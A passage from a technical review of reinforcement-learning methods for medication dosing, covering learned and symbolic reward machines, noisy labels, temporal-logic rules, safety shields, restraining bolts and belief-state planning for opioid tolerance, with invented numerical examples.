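If nobody knows the right machine, an algorithm can look for one in recorded runs. *Learning Reward Machines* gives the algorithm a labelling function and a maximum number of machine states. The algorithm scores each candidate by how far it narrows down the next event. Each step adds the logarithm of the number of next events that are possible given the machine state and the current event, so one possible event adds 0 and four add log 4. The algorithm looks for the machine with the lowest total. For large datasets, the best search method started from a random machine, repeatedly made the single change that improved the score most, and restarted when it got stuck. In three partially observable tasks, agents that learned a machine this way could clearly outperform agents with recurrent networks.

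Two features of the method would cause problems for dosing. The first is an optional shortcut that can reduce a run of identical events to one, since how long an agent spends in a hallway rarely matters. But this turns HHHN into HN and erases the three high doses in a row. The shortcut also requires that if an event brings the machine into a state, the same event keeps it there. The drug-stopping machine breaks that rule twice as it counts from one high dose to three, so the algorithm could never find it with the shortcut on.

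The second problem is that the score depends only on which events are possible, not on how likely they are. Suppose a certain history raises the risk of a breathing emergency from 0.1% to 10%. An emergency is possible with or without that history, so separating the two cases does not improve the score. With enough data, a machine that leaves out this history can score as well as a perfect one.

### Counting doses

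A reward machine has a fixed number of states, so it cannot count without limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues list counting how often something has happened as a task that reward machines cannot express. A reward machine can count up to a maximum, but it needs a separate state for each value. Tracking a doxorubicin total from 0 to 550 mg/m² in steps of 10 takes 56 states. Adding a second drug with its own total of the same size takes 56 × 56 = 3,136 states, one for every combination. Related drugs could share one total if their doses were converted to a common scale, but a drug that damages a different organ would need its own.

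With CRM, each step would then produce 3,136 updates. An agent that stores its values in a table would also have to learn about 440 and 450 mg/m² separately. Rounding also adds errors. If the labelling function rounds each dose of 54 mg/m² to 50, the machine records 550 after eleven doses when the true total is 594.

*Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters that the machine's transitions can change and test. One counter replaces the 56 states, and two replace the 3,136. The agent has to observe the counters as well as the machine state, so for a drug total this amounts to state augmentation with a running total, plus a record of the stage of treatment.

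A pushdown machine instead has a stack, a list where the last item in is the first one out. Suppose a doctor raised a dose by 10, then 5, then 20, and a rule says a taper must undo these increases in reverse order. The machine would put each increase on the stack and remove them one at a time, however many there were. Few dosing rules need a stack. For example, applying the benzodiazepine guideline's cuts of 5% to 10% requires the current dose and the time since the last cut, but not the order of the original increases.

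### Reading numbers directly

Ordinary reward machines need someone to write a labelling function for each task. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) remove this step by letting each transition test the numbers in the environment state. A transition might apply when glucose is below 70. The tests leading out of a machine state must cover every possible reading, and no reading may lead to two different states. These rules help catch design mistakes. If a state's only transitions are for doses above 50 mg and doses below 50 mg, the machine is invalid because it has no transition for a dose of exactly 50 mg.

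Symbolic machines can test a total against a limit but cannot compute the total. Their tests apply only to the current environment state, so that state must already include the cumulative dose.

Krug and Neider also give an algorithm that learns the machine from rewards. It starts with a one-state machine and trains the agent. Whenever the environment gives a reward that the machine did not predict, the algorithm stores that run as a counterexample and builds a new machine consistent with every counterexample so far. In their experiments, the symbolic methods matched existing reward-machine methods and beat ordinary learners. But for a rule about abrupt stopping, the first counterexample would be a patient who had already stopped abruptly, so this kind of learning should be done in a simulator or on existing records. It also can't be used to find a harm that the reward never penalised.

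### Rewards that vary

A reward machine is harder to learn when the same history does not always bring the same reward. Suppose an abrupt stop brings a reward of −17 for one patient and −22 for the next. An ordinary learner either finds no machine that fits both or adds states to explain a difference that is only noise. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) give each transition a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number. Their algorithm treats a reward as consistent with a transition if it lies within a known distance of the transition's average. With a distance of 5, one transition with an average reward of −20 fits both patients' rewards.

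The method assumes that two transitions have the same average reward if all their possible rewards fit within a single band as wide as the noise allows. Rare, severe harm breaks this assumption. For example, an abrupt stop might usually carry a penalty near 0 but occasionally cause a seizure, with a penalty of 1,000, so the allowed distance has to be 500 and the band runs from 0 to 1,000. A safe stop whose penalty is always 0 fits into the same band, so the algorithm is not guaranteed to tell the two apart, even though the abrupt stop is far more dangerous.

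### When the labels are wrong

Toro Icarte and colleagues assume that the labelling function never makes a mistake, and acknowledge that this is unrealistic for many problems. Simulations can hide labelling errors that would occur in practice. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a driving agent with a reward machine gets the positions and speeds of nearby cars directly from the simulator, whereas a real car would have to estimate them from its sensors. In medicine, a pharmacy record may show a dose that the patient never took.

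A single wrong label can cancel a penalty. If the record shows the second day of HHHN as L, the drug-stopping machine goes from One high back to Start, and the abrupt stop goes unpenalized. Even if each day's label is right 98% of the time, there is a 45% chance of at least one error in 30 days. How long an error lasts depends on the machine. If the patient keeps taking high doses, three correct labels in a row return the drug-stopping machine to Dependent. A counter does not recover this way, so a dose left out of a lifetime total is never added back.

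One remedy is to keep a probability for each machine state instead of committing to one. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) took this approach for a simplified kind of reward, and Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, extended it to reward machines in general. Write $b_t(u)$ for the probability that the machine should be in state $u$, $\sigma$ for the true events and $\tilde\sigma_t$ for the reported ones. The update is

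$$b_{t+1}(u') \propto \sum_u b_t(u) \sum_{\sigma:\, \delta_u(u,\sigma)=u'} P(\sigma \mid u)\, P(\tilde\sigma_t \mid \sigma).$$

The inner sum covers every set of true events that would move the machine from $u$ to $u'$, and weights each set by how likely it is and how likely it is to produce the reported label. For example, suppose the machine is certainly in Two high and today's record shows H. If high doses and missed doses were equally likely beforehand, and the record is right 90% of the time, the machine is in Dependent with probability 0.9 and Start with probability 0.1. If the patient then takes nothing, the expected cost is 18.

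The formula treats each day's error as independent of the others, given what really happened, but some errors repeat. A patient with a second, unrecorded supplier may take a high dose every day while the record shows none. After three such days, the calculation with 90% accurate records gives a probability of 0.1³, or 0.001, that the patient took three high doses. More records of the same kind would increase confidence in the belief without making it more accurate.

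### Letting models write the labels and the machine

Parac and Ardon tested whether general-purpose AI models can do the designer's work. They used Gemma 4, an open model from Google, to label images. Its labels were 99.6% accurate in a simple grid world and 85.7% accurate in a simulated robot scene with a drawer, a window and two locks. In the robot scene, it was only 59% accurate on whether the window was fully open. Always answering "no" would have been right 64% of the time.

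The next table shows how often trained agents completed the robot tasks, averaged over five training runs. The first column of results is for agents that treat every label as correct, the second for agents that use probabilities over machine states, and the third for agents that use the true labels.

| Task | Labels treated as correct | Probabilities over machine states | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
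| Open the drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close both and lock them | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put the cube in the drawer | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put the cube in the drawer and open the window | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

On three of the four tasks, tracking probabilities compensated for nearly all the labelling errors. Much of the gain came from background knowledge, such as knowing that a locked drawer cannot open. A simpler version that tracked probabilities without this knowledge did no better than treating every label as correct. The method also needs the model's error rates, which Parac and Ardon estimated from a set of correctly labelled runs. A hospital would need similar data, perhaps from patients whose actual doses it had verified. The task of closing and locking still failed about half the time, which Parac and Ardon attributed to the model's difficulty recognising a closed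 drawer and window.

Small error rates can matter even in simple tasks. When the researchers flipped 2% of the labels in the grid world, success on a task with ordering rules fell from at least 0.98 to 0.55 for agents that treated labels as correct, and to 0.79 for those that kept probabilities.

Gemma 4 was better at writing the machines, producing one equivalent to the expert's in 114 of 120 attempts when given only descriptions of the tasks in ordinary English. The other six were malformed, so a program could catch them before training. When the model also received the expert's list of events, all 120 were correct. The agents in the table trained with the expert's machines, so none of their failures came from mistakes in writing the machine.

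These tasks had precise descriptions, such as "Go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle". An instruction to taper slowly is much less precise, because it doesn't specify what counts as slow or how many high doses make a taper necessary. Even a precise instruction can be wrong. A language model could translate the rule about three high doses in a row perfectly, and the resulting machine would still apply no penalty when a patient on the HHL pattern stopped abruptly.

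## What can temporal-logic rules say about doses, order and timing?

With temporal logic, a designer writes a rule as a formula and an algorithm builds the automaton, so the designer doesn't have to work out every state and transition, as they would when writing a reward machine by hand. The same formula can be used to compute a reward, block an action, or measure how close a patient came to danger.

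### The operators

Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic, or LTL, in 1977 to check computer programs. An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, a sequence of steps with a list of the facts that hold at each one. The ordinary symbols ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then) combine facts within a step, and temporal operators connect one step to others.

| Operator | Symbol | True at a step when |
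|---|---|---|
| Next | X p | p holds at the following step |
| Always | G p | p holds now and at every later step |
| Eventually | F p | p holds now or at some later step |
| Until | p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that |
| Previous | Y p | p held at the step before |
| Once | O p | p holds now or held at some earlier step |
| Since | p S q | q holds now or held earlier, and p has held at every step after that |

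If d stands for a dose and c for a check of the pharmacy file, then ¬d U c means "no dose until someone has checked the file". It also requires the check to happen eventually, so a trace with no dose and no check breaks the rule.

The rule "no second dose within three steps" is

$$G\big(d \to \neg X d \wedge \neg XX d \wedge \neg XXX d\big).$$

In these traces, 1 marks a step with a dose and 0 marks a step without one. The trace 1 0 0 0 1 0 passes because three dose-free steps follow the first dose, and the only step after the second dose is also dose-free. The trace 1 0 0 1 0 0 fails because the second dose comes at step 4, the third step after the first dose.

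Small differences in wording matter at the end of a trace. If the designer had written X¬d instead of ¬Xd, and made the same change for the later steps, the first trace would fail too, because X¬d requires a next step to exist and the trace ends one step after the second dose.

In the failing trace, the part of the formula inside G is false at step 1, but the dose that breaks the rule comes at step 4. Past operators put the failure where it belongs:

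$$G\big(d \to \neg Y d \wedge \neg YY d \wedge \neg YYY d\big).$$

The same traces pass and fail, but an agent or an alarm can now evaluate each dose at the moment of giving it.

These rules count steps, and three steps could take one hour or twelve if decisions come at irregular times. Metric temporal logic solves this by attaching a time interval to an operator. With time in hours, "six hours between doses" becomes

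$$G\big(d \to G_{(0,6)}\, \neg d\big).$$

Doses at 8:00 and 13:30 break this rule. Doses at 8:00 and 14:00 satisfy it, because the interval excludes its endpoints.

The rule against stopping abruptly needs "since". Use H, L and N for days with a high dose, a low dose and no drug, as in the drug-stopping machine, and let $h_3$ mean that today and the previous two days were all high. The rule is

$$G\big(N \to \neg Y(H \wedge (\neg N\; S\; h_3))\big).$$

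The rule forbids a drug-free day if the previous day's dose was high and the patient has had no drug-free day since a run of three high-dose days. HHHN (three high-dose days, then a drug-free day) breaks the rule, but HHHLN does not, because a low-dose day comes before the drug-free one. The machine gives the same results. To require a week of low doses before stopping, the designer replaces the single H in the rule with "the last seven days were not all low". Making the same change to the machine by hand would mean replacing its one Tapering state with seven.

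### From a formula to an automaton

*Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2017) describes how to turn a formula over finite traces into an automaton. After each step, the algorithm calculates what the rest of the trace must do for the formula to be true. Each distinct set of remaining requirements becomes a state of the automaton. The automaton for the three-step rule is small.

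| Automaton state | After a dose | After no dose |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Wait 3 | Free |
| Wait 3 | Broken | Wait 2 |
| Wait 2 | Broken | Wait 1 |
| Wait 1 | Broken | Free |
| Broken | Broken | Broken |

The passing trace moves through Wait 3, Wait 2, Wait 1, Free, Wait 3 and Wait 2. The failing trace goes from Wait 1 to Broken at step 4.

Other rules need far more states. With hourly decisions, "at most two doses in any 24 hours" takes 277, because the automaton must record the time of each recent dose. Raising the limit to four doses takes more than 8,800. In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. The algorithm first builds an automaton that can be exponentially large and may be in several states at once. Converting it into one that is always in a single state can increase the size exponentially again. Brafman and colleagues note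 that the automata are usually manageable in practice. They also prove that if each formula's automaton is as small as possible, so is the combined model, but combining a 5-state rule with a 277-state rule can still take up to 1,385 states.

Their method uses linear dynamic logic, which adds repeating patterns to LTL. Unlike LTL, it can express "a blood test every second day, with extra tests allowed in between". This does not increase the worst-case size of the automaton.

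The designer assigns each formula a reward value, which the agent receives at every step where the trace so far satisfies the formula. The agent's state includes the current state of each automaton, so the reward is Markov, as with reward machines.

This scheme has a trap for rules that begin with "always". Suppose the three-step rule is worth 1 point per step. The trace 1 0 0 1 0 0 earns a point for each of its first three steps and nothing afterwards. Once the automaton is in Broken, the agent has nothing more to lose and no reason to space its later doses. A better design gives a penalty whenever

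$$d \wedge (Y d \vee YY d \vee YYY d)$$

is true, so that every badly spaced dose costs something. "Once" has the opposite problem. If "a taper has begun at some point" is worth 5 points, the agent collects 5 points on every day after the taper starts. Among the examples in Brafman and colleagues' appendix are a formula that pays only the first time an event occurs and another that pays at most once every k steps.

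### Blocking unsafe actions

A penalty discourages an action without preventing it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed a shield, a separate program that enforces a temporal-logic rule during and after training. A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the agent's choice and replace it if unsafe. The second kind works even with an agent that is already trained.

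For the three-step rule, a shield only has to remove "dose" from the list whenever the automaton is in a Wait state. Other rules require planning ahead. In Alshiekh and colleagues' main example, a controller opens and closes the valve on a 100-litre water tank. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and sometimes nothing flows out. The shield therefore prevents the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the next three seconds could add 6 litres. Insulin is similar because a dose keeps working for hours and can't be removed.

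The shield comes from a game between the controller and the environment. For the tank, combining the rule's automaton with a simplified model of the water level produces a game with 602 states. An algorithm works backwards from the failure states and marks every state from which the environment could force a failure, whatever the controller does. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state.

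In tests, learners with and without the shield all found the best policy for the tank, but the shielded ones did so much faster. In a grid world, a robot had to visit coloured areas without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. The shield took two seconds to compute, and only robots without it received negative rewards. This is good evidence that shields can enforce rules about history when the model is right. However, the grid-world shield used an exact model of the environment, and nobody has an exact model of a patient.

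In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues emphasise that a shield's guarantees hold only relative to its model. If the model of a drug omits withdrawal, the shield will allow an abrupt stop. A shield also needs at least one safe action to choose from. If a hospital has one rule against stopping an opioid abruptly and another against giving it when breathing is slow, every option breaks a rule when a dependent patient's breathing slows. Könighofer and colleagues suggest preparing a fallback for these cases, such as a fixed emergency action or the least risky action available.

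Few drugs are completely safe, so a medical shield would have to allow some risk, and missing history can then become a problem again. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four decisions. At each one, the agent can take a risky action with a 10% chance of disaster or a cautious one with none, and the limit for the whole run is 10%. The type of shield they favour allows an action if the agent could still keep the risk from that decision onward within the limit. It doesn't count risks the agent has already taken, so it allows the risky action all four times. An agent that takes it every time has a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

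A shield that counted past risks would prevent this. Könighofer and colleagues object that such shields tend to be overcautious and hard to compute, and that they restrict the agent because of dangers it has already escaped. The last objection is reasonable for collisions, which happen at once or not at all, but it is much weaker for doxorubicin, because a patient who seems well after eight doses may still develop heart failure years later.

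### Giving the agent the rule's memory

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) uses temporal-logic rules to influence an agent that cannot observe the events in those rules. A restraining bolt has its own sensors and runs the automaton for each rule. It passes the automaton's state to the agent, along with extra reward for satisfying the rule. In a hospital, the bolt could read the pharmacy file and send a dosing agent only "dependent" or "not dependent".

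In one experiment, a simulated robot served drinks and snacks at a party. The robot could not recognise people or remember what it had given them. The rule was to serve each person exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors. The bolt tracked each person's identity, age and items received. With two guests, the robot reached a perfect score of four correct deliveries after about one minute of simulation.

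The robot learned quickly, but the task was tiny. De Giacomo and colleagues also set each experiment's time limit long enough to ensure training found a policy that followed the rule, so the results don't show how often training would fail. Unlike a shield, a bolt cannot guarantee compliance during training or afterwards. An agent also has to train with the bolt, so a hospital could not simply attach one to a finished system.

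The proof that the automaton's state gives the agent all it needs assumes that, once the agent knows this state and its own observations, the facts only the bolt can observe don't help predict what happens next. This assumption can fail for drugs, because patients with very different levels of tolerance may all count as "dependent".

### How close a signal came to breaking a rule

A true-or-false rule treats a glucose reading of 71 the same as one of 120, and a reading of 69 the same as one of 40. Signal temporal logic, or STL, applies temporal operators to measured quantities and can give a score called robustness. The score is positive if the signal satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it, and its size is the margin. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, set out how to calculate it:

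- For "glucose is above 70", the score is the reading minus 70.
- For "A and B", it is the smaller of the two scores, and for "A or B" the larger.
- For "always" over a time interval, it is the smallest score in the interval, and for "eventually" the largest.

The rule that glucose must stay above 70 for the next four hours is written $G_{[0,4]}(g > 70)$. Its score is the lowest reading minus 70, so hourly readings of 150, 120, 95, 82 and 88 score 12, and readings of 150, 110, 75, 64 and 90 score −6.

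During treatment, the score is a range because some readings are still to come. After readings of 150, 120 and 95, the score can be at most 25. If glucose could still fall as low as 40, the score could be as low as −30. Once a reading of 64 arrives, the top of the range drops to −6, and the rule is broken whatever the later readings are.

Robustness scores can help find failures before a patient encounters them. Cameron, Fainekos, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used them to test the artificial pancreas, a device that reads glucose levels and automatically adjusts an insulin pump. A search program varies the conditions in a simulation, such as the size and timing of meals, to find lower scores. A negative score means the controller broke the rule under those conditions. If the search finds no negative score, the controller may still be unsafe, because the search cannot cover every situation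 and the simulated patient may differ from real ones.

The score depends only on the worst moment, so it can rank harms in the wrong order. A single glucose reading of 64 scores −6, which is worse than the −5 for a whole night at 65, though the night is probably more dangerous. If a rule covers both glucose and insulin, the score is the smaller of a margin in mg/dL and a margin in units of insulin, so changing the units of measurement can change which margin counts. The designer therefore has to decide how many mg/dL are as serious as one unit of insulin.

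### Combining timed rules with reward machines

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use STL formulas to produce the events that move a reward machine from one state to the next. An event can then be a pattern over time, such as "glucose has been below 80 for half an hour", without extra machine states to count the minutes.

In their first experiment, an agent had to find a key and open a door in grids of different sizes. For each size, they trained five agents with their method and five with PPO, a standard learning algorithm.

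| Grid | Mean reward, machine with STL | Mean reward, PPO alone | Mean steps, machine with STL | Mean steps, PPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 0.972 | 0.972 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 × 12 | 0.979 | 0.197 | 27 | 926 |

PPO's average on the large grid is what one success in five runs would produce, so the gap is large but rests on few runs. The reward machine also split the task into two stages and let the agent observe which stage it was in, so the result doesn't show how much the temporal logic contributed, particularly since having the key is a simple event that an ordinary reward machine could track.

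The second experiment is better evidence for timed formulas. A cart had to move to a region on the left and then to one on the right while balancing a pole. It earned 1 point per step at first, 2 after reaching the left region and 10 in the right one. Some of the ten trained agents stayed on the left and scored about 800. The researchers then added a formula that ended the run if, from some step between 100 and 200, the cart stayed on the left for the next 300 steps. With this rule, all ten agents eventually scored about 3,000.

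Gómez Ruiz and colleagues recommend that the formulas used as events cover short periods. The score of a formula that covers a long period gives little information until the period is nearly over, and including that score in the reward can make the reward non-Markov again. This limitation is a drawback for dosing, where tolerance can take weeks to build.

### Exposure that adds up

A formula in standard temporal logic can compare the current dose with a limit, or count equal doses up to a fixed number. It cannot add up doses of arbitrary size, because its automaton, like a reward machine, has a fixed number of states.

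The simplest remedy is to calculate the total outside the logic and supply it as a signal. If D is the cumulative dose of doxorubicin, the rule is $G(D \le 450)$. The water level in the tank example is also a running total, inflow minus outflow, and the shield receives it as an input. Another remedy is to extend the logic with an operator that sums or integrates a signal over a period.

For this rule, the robustness score so far is 450 − D, the dose remaining in the budget. At a total of 400 mg/m² it is 50, enough for one more dose. Sootla and colleagues add this same number to the agent's state. Like a fixed penalty per dose, it does not reflect the greater risk of later doses. A designer could instead limit the estimated risk of heart failure, for example with $G(H(D) \le 8\%)$.

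Even with the right total, a formula without a robustness score cannot express degrees of harm, because Subramani and colleagues' result about three treatments applies here too. Several formulas with different penalties can distinguish a mild harm from a fatal one, but someone still has to choose the penalties.

### Which rules can an agent learn to follow?

Writing a rule does not ensure that an agent can learn to satisfy it. The usual standard is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which means that after a finite amount of experience, the agent will very probably have a policy close to the best one. The designer must be able to calculate that amount in advance, without knowing how the environment behaves.

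Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) that an LTL formula has such a guarantee if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether it is true. This includes "no organ damage in the first 30 days" but not "no organ damage, ever".

An example with two drugs shows why. Each dose of either drug has a small probability p of causing a permanent effect, and otherwise does nothing. One drug's effect is a cure and the other's is organ damage, but the agent does not know which drug is which. If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing either effect in 1,000 doses is only 9.5%. If the agent sees neither, it has to guess, and if it guesses wrong and keeps giving the harmful drug indefinitely, the drug will eventually cause damage. More doses to learn from would help at this value of p, but for any fixed number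 of doses there is a smaller p that causes the same problem. If the agent instead gives one dose a day for only 30 days, a wrong guess leads to damage with a probability of just 0.3%.

When a rule has no time limit, a tiny difference between policies can also determine whether they satisfy it. A policy with a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the rule each day will eventually break it, while a policy that never breaks it satisfies it fully. Subramani and colleagues point out that a small change in policy can cause this kind of jump under LTL, whereas the return from a reward machine changes only gradually.

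This gradual change makes reward machines learnable. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, proved that a PAC guarantee exists if, for any margin ε, there is a number of steps after which nothing can change a trace's value by more than ε. Discounted reward machines meet this condition. For example, if a machine gives a penalty of between 0 and 20 each day and γ = 0.99, everything after the first 757 days can change the return by at most 1 point.

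The guarantee therefore depends on the same discounting that makes an agent give little weight to late harm. Heart failure from doxorubicin can easily come after day 757. The guarantee is also weak in practice because it requires a finite but possibly enormous amount of experience.

These results matter less for rules about the spacing of doses. Yang and colleagues' impossibility proof covers environments the agent knows nothing about, but the agent controls the spacing itself, so a shield can enforce the three-step rule from the first day without any learning. The difficulty applies to rules about what the drug does to the patient. For those, a designer can set a time limit or make assumptions about the drug based on pharmacology.

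### Harms that no rule mentions

A formula covers only the harms someone thought to write down. The rule against stopping abruptly has the same gap for patients on the HHL pattern as the drug-stopping machine. A shield would not close this gap, because it enforces only what the formula requires. Similarly, an agent could follow the six-hour rule and still give too large a dose to someone who has lost their tolerance.

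The rule also depends on observing the right events. If a patient takes a tablet from home at noon and the hospital gives another at two, the hospital's records contain only the second. The recorded trace then satisfies the six-hour rule, even though the patient took the two doses two hours apart. A shield that reads those records would allow the second dose.

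## How should an agent act when the relevant history is unknown?

Running totals, reward machines and shields all need a starting value. If nobody recorded a new patient's earlier drug use, the designer has to guess. Starting a dose counter at zero assumes that the patient has never taken the drug. If that is wrong, a patient who is tolerant to opioids is left in pain, and one who has already had doxorubicin gets too much of it in total.

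The agent can keep a belief state, which gives a probability to each condition the patient might be in. The lasting effects of past doses, such as tolerance, determine what the next dose will do, so the agent needs probabilities only for those effects and doesn't have to work out every past dose.

### Updating a belief

Let $b(s)$ be the probability that the environment is in state $s$. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Kaelbling and colleagues calculate the new probability of each state $s'$ as

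$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

The sum uses the transition function $T$ to give the probability of each new state before the observation. The factor $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observing $o$ if action $a$ led to $s'$, so it gives more weight to states that make the observation likely. Dividing by $\Pr(o \mid a,b)$ makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

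In their example, a robot is in a row of four squares. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot starts in one of those three with equal probability and tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise sends it west. After two attempts without seeing the goal, the probability that it is in the fourth square has risen from 33% to 74%. Failing to observe something can be strong evidence, as when a dosing agent sees no reaction to a drug.

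The transition function matters when the hidden condition can change between observations. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that a patient is tolerant, and a tolerant patient has a 50% chance of losing tolerance each week without the drug. The probability that the patient is still tolerant falls to about 48% after one week off the drug and 24% after two. An old test result therefore becomes weaker evidence of current tolerance, even if no newer result contradicts it.

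### Why the belief can replace the history

In *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observed Systems*, Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022) credit Åström (1965) with showing that an agent can treat its belief as a fully observed state. If the model is right, two histories that lead to the same belief also lead to the same predictions about everything that follows, so remembering which one occurred would not help the agent choose. The belief therefore has the Markov property and meets both of Sinha and Mahajan's conditions for an agent state.

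The expected reward of an action is the average over the possible states:

$$\rho(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a).$$

Kaelbling and colleagues concede that this looks odd, because the agent seems to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that a correct model makes the probabilities match the real frequencies, so the expected reward is real too. That defence fails when the model is wrong. For example, an agent that overestimates the chance of tolerance also overestimates the benefit of a high dose.

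### Two test doses

In the earlier example of the two opioid patients, with the same invented payoffs, let $b$ be the probability that the patient is tolerant. A high dose has an expected payoff of $10b - 100(1-b) = 110b - 100$, and a low dose has $-5b + 4(1-b) = 4 - 9b$. The high dose is better only when $b$ exceeds 104/119, or about 0.874.

On a graph, the best payoff at each belief is the higher of two straight lines, which cross at a low point of −3.9. Longer plans also produce straight segments that join into a bowl shape. Smallwood and Sondik used this shape in their 1973 algorithm for finding optimal policies. Payoffs tend to be lowest in the middle, where the agent is too unsure to choose well.

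Suppose the agent starts at $b = 0.5$ and can give a small test dose. The test dose causes no visible sedation in 90% of tolerant patients and 20% of the others. After one such clear result, the probability of tolerance is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 0.82.$$

Each clear result multiplies the odds of tolerance by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each result with sedation divides them by 8.

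| Test results | Probability of tolerance | Better dose |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | Low |
| One clear | 0.82 | Low |
| One clear, one with sedation | 0.36 | Low |
| Two clear | 0.95 | High |
| Three clear | 0.99 | High |

After one clear result, the patient is probably tolerant, but a high dose would still average −10, compared with −3.4 for a low one. Choosing the high dose would mean acting on the most probable state, which Kaelbling and colleagues warn is not good enough in general.

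### What a test is worth

If the agent gives the high dose only after two clear results, it averages 3.5 points per patient, compared with −0.5 without tests and 7 with the pharmacy file. Among 1,000 patients, half of them tolerant, this plan still harms about 20 who have no earlier exposure but pass both tests and receive the high dose. Requiring a third clear result cuts that number to 4 and raises the average to 4.6, but 27% of tolerant patients then fail at least one test and stay in pain.

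A single test is worth nothing to this agent, even if it is free, because the low dose is better whatever the result. An agent that looks only one test ahead would therefore never start testing. Yet if each test costs 1 point in delay and discomfort, the two-test plan still averages 1.9. (The agent can stop if the first test causes sedation, so it needs 1.55 tests per patient on average.)

The value of a test depends on whether its result could change the agent's decision. At the pain clinic where nine in ten patients are tolerant, an agent without a test would give everyone the high dose. If a test shows sedation, the agent changes that decision, so one free test raises the average from −1 to 6.

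Testing first is most valuable when a mistake is hard to undo. A patient given too little painkiller can have more an hour later, but one given too much may already have stopped breathing. *Tiger* describes a similar problem, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Listening at the doors carries a penalty and can give the wrong answer, but opening the wrong door is much worse. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that their framework does not separate actions that gather information from actions that change the world. A low dose, for example, relieves some pain and also shows how the patient reacts.

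Asking the patient may be better still. Suppose that 95% of tolerant patients and 10% of the others report taking opioids every day. If a patient says yes and then has one clear test dose, the probability that the patient is tolerant is 0.98. A plan that requires both results averages 4.9 and halves the maximum number of test doses. The patient's report and the test dose also tend to be wrong for different reasons.

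The calculation for two test doses assumes that their results are independent once we know whether the patient is tolerant. But some people may not look sedated after a small dose even if they aren't tolerant. In the extreme case, each patient reacts the same way every time, so a second clear result gives no new information. The true probability that the patient is tolerant stays at 0.82, but the agent calculates 0.95 and gives a high dose that averages −10.

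The calculation also assumes that testing leaves tolerance unchanged and that the first dose is gone before the second. Repeated doses could themselves build tolerance, and leftover drug would make the second test stronger than the first. The number of tests needed also depends on the starting probability. If only one patient in ten is tolerant, two clear results raise the probability of tolerance to 0.69, and the agent needs a third to pass the threshold.

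### When the model leaves out the harmful variable

Suppose the only hidden variable in the agent's model is whether the patient's pain is mild or severe. The model assumes that a low dose relieves mild pain 80% of the time and severe pain 30% of the time. But the opioid itself is causing this patient's pain, which is the condition the FDA warns about, and three low doses bring no relief. Each failure multiplies the odds of severe pain by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, so three failures raise its probability from 50% to 98%. The agent becomes almost certain that the patient needs more of the opioid, even though the opioid is causing the pain.

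Test doses do not help this agent detect tolerance either. Its model gives the same chance of sedation for mild and severe pain, so no result changes the odds between them. The agent's belief covers only pain, so further tests cannot give it a probability of tolerance. Tests also fail if the model includes tolerance but starts its probability at exactly zero, because each update multiplies that probability and leaves it at zero.

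The denominator of the update is the probability the model gave to what the agent then observed. A very low value can signal that the model is wrong, which makes it a partial safeguard. If a model predicts sedation after 45% of test doses in every patient, the probability of ten doses in a row without sedation is about 1 in 400. The agent could hand the case to a doctor after a run that unlikely. But like the statistical tests for missing history, this check only catches errors that affect something the system measures.

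### The cost of planning with beliefs

Updating a belief about two conditions takes one line of arithmetic, but planning with it is much harder because a plan has to specify an action for every sequence of observations that might occur. With three actions (test, low dose and high dose) and two possible observations, there are 27 two-step plans, about 14 million four-step plans and about 600 trillion five-step plans.

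Many of these plans are never the best choice, and Kaelbling and colleagues' "witness" algorithm avoids generating most of them. Exact planning is still PSPACE-complete, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Subramanian and colleagues note that exact algorithms' worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of hidden states. A model with ten levels each of tolerance, organ damage and drug resistance already has 1,000 hidden states.

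Practical methods approximate. Maier and colleagues, whose paclitaxel agent used the grades of earlier side effects, also tested dosing methods based on beliefs. They represented each patient by a collection of possible versions, each with its own parameters and a weight. After every blood count, Bayes' rule increased the weights of the versions that had predicted it well. One method then chose the next dose to minimise

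$$\tfrac{2}{3}\Pr(\text{grade 4}) + \tfrac{1}{3}\Pr(\text{grade 0}),$$

so the most severe side effect (grade 4) counts twice as much as a sign that the dose was too weak (grade 0).

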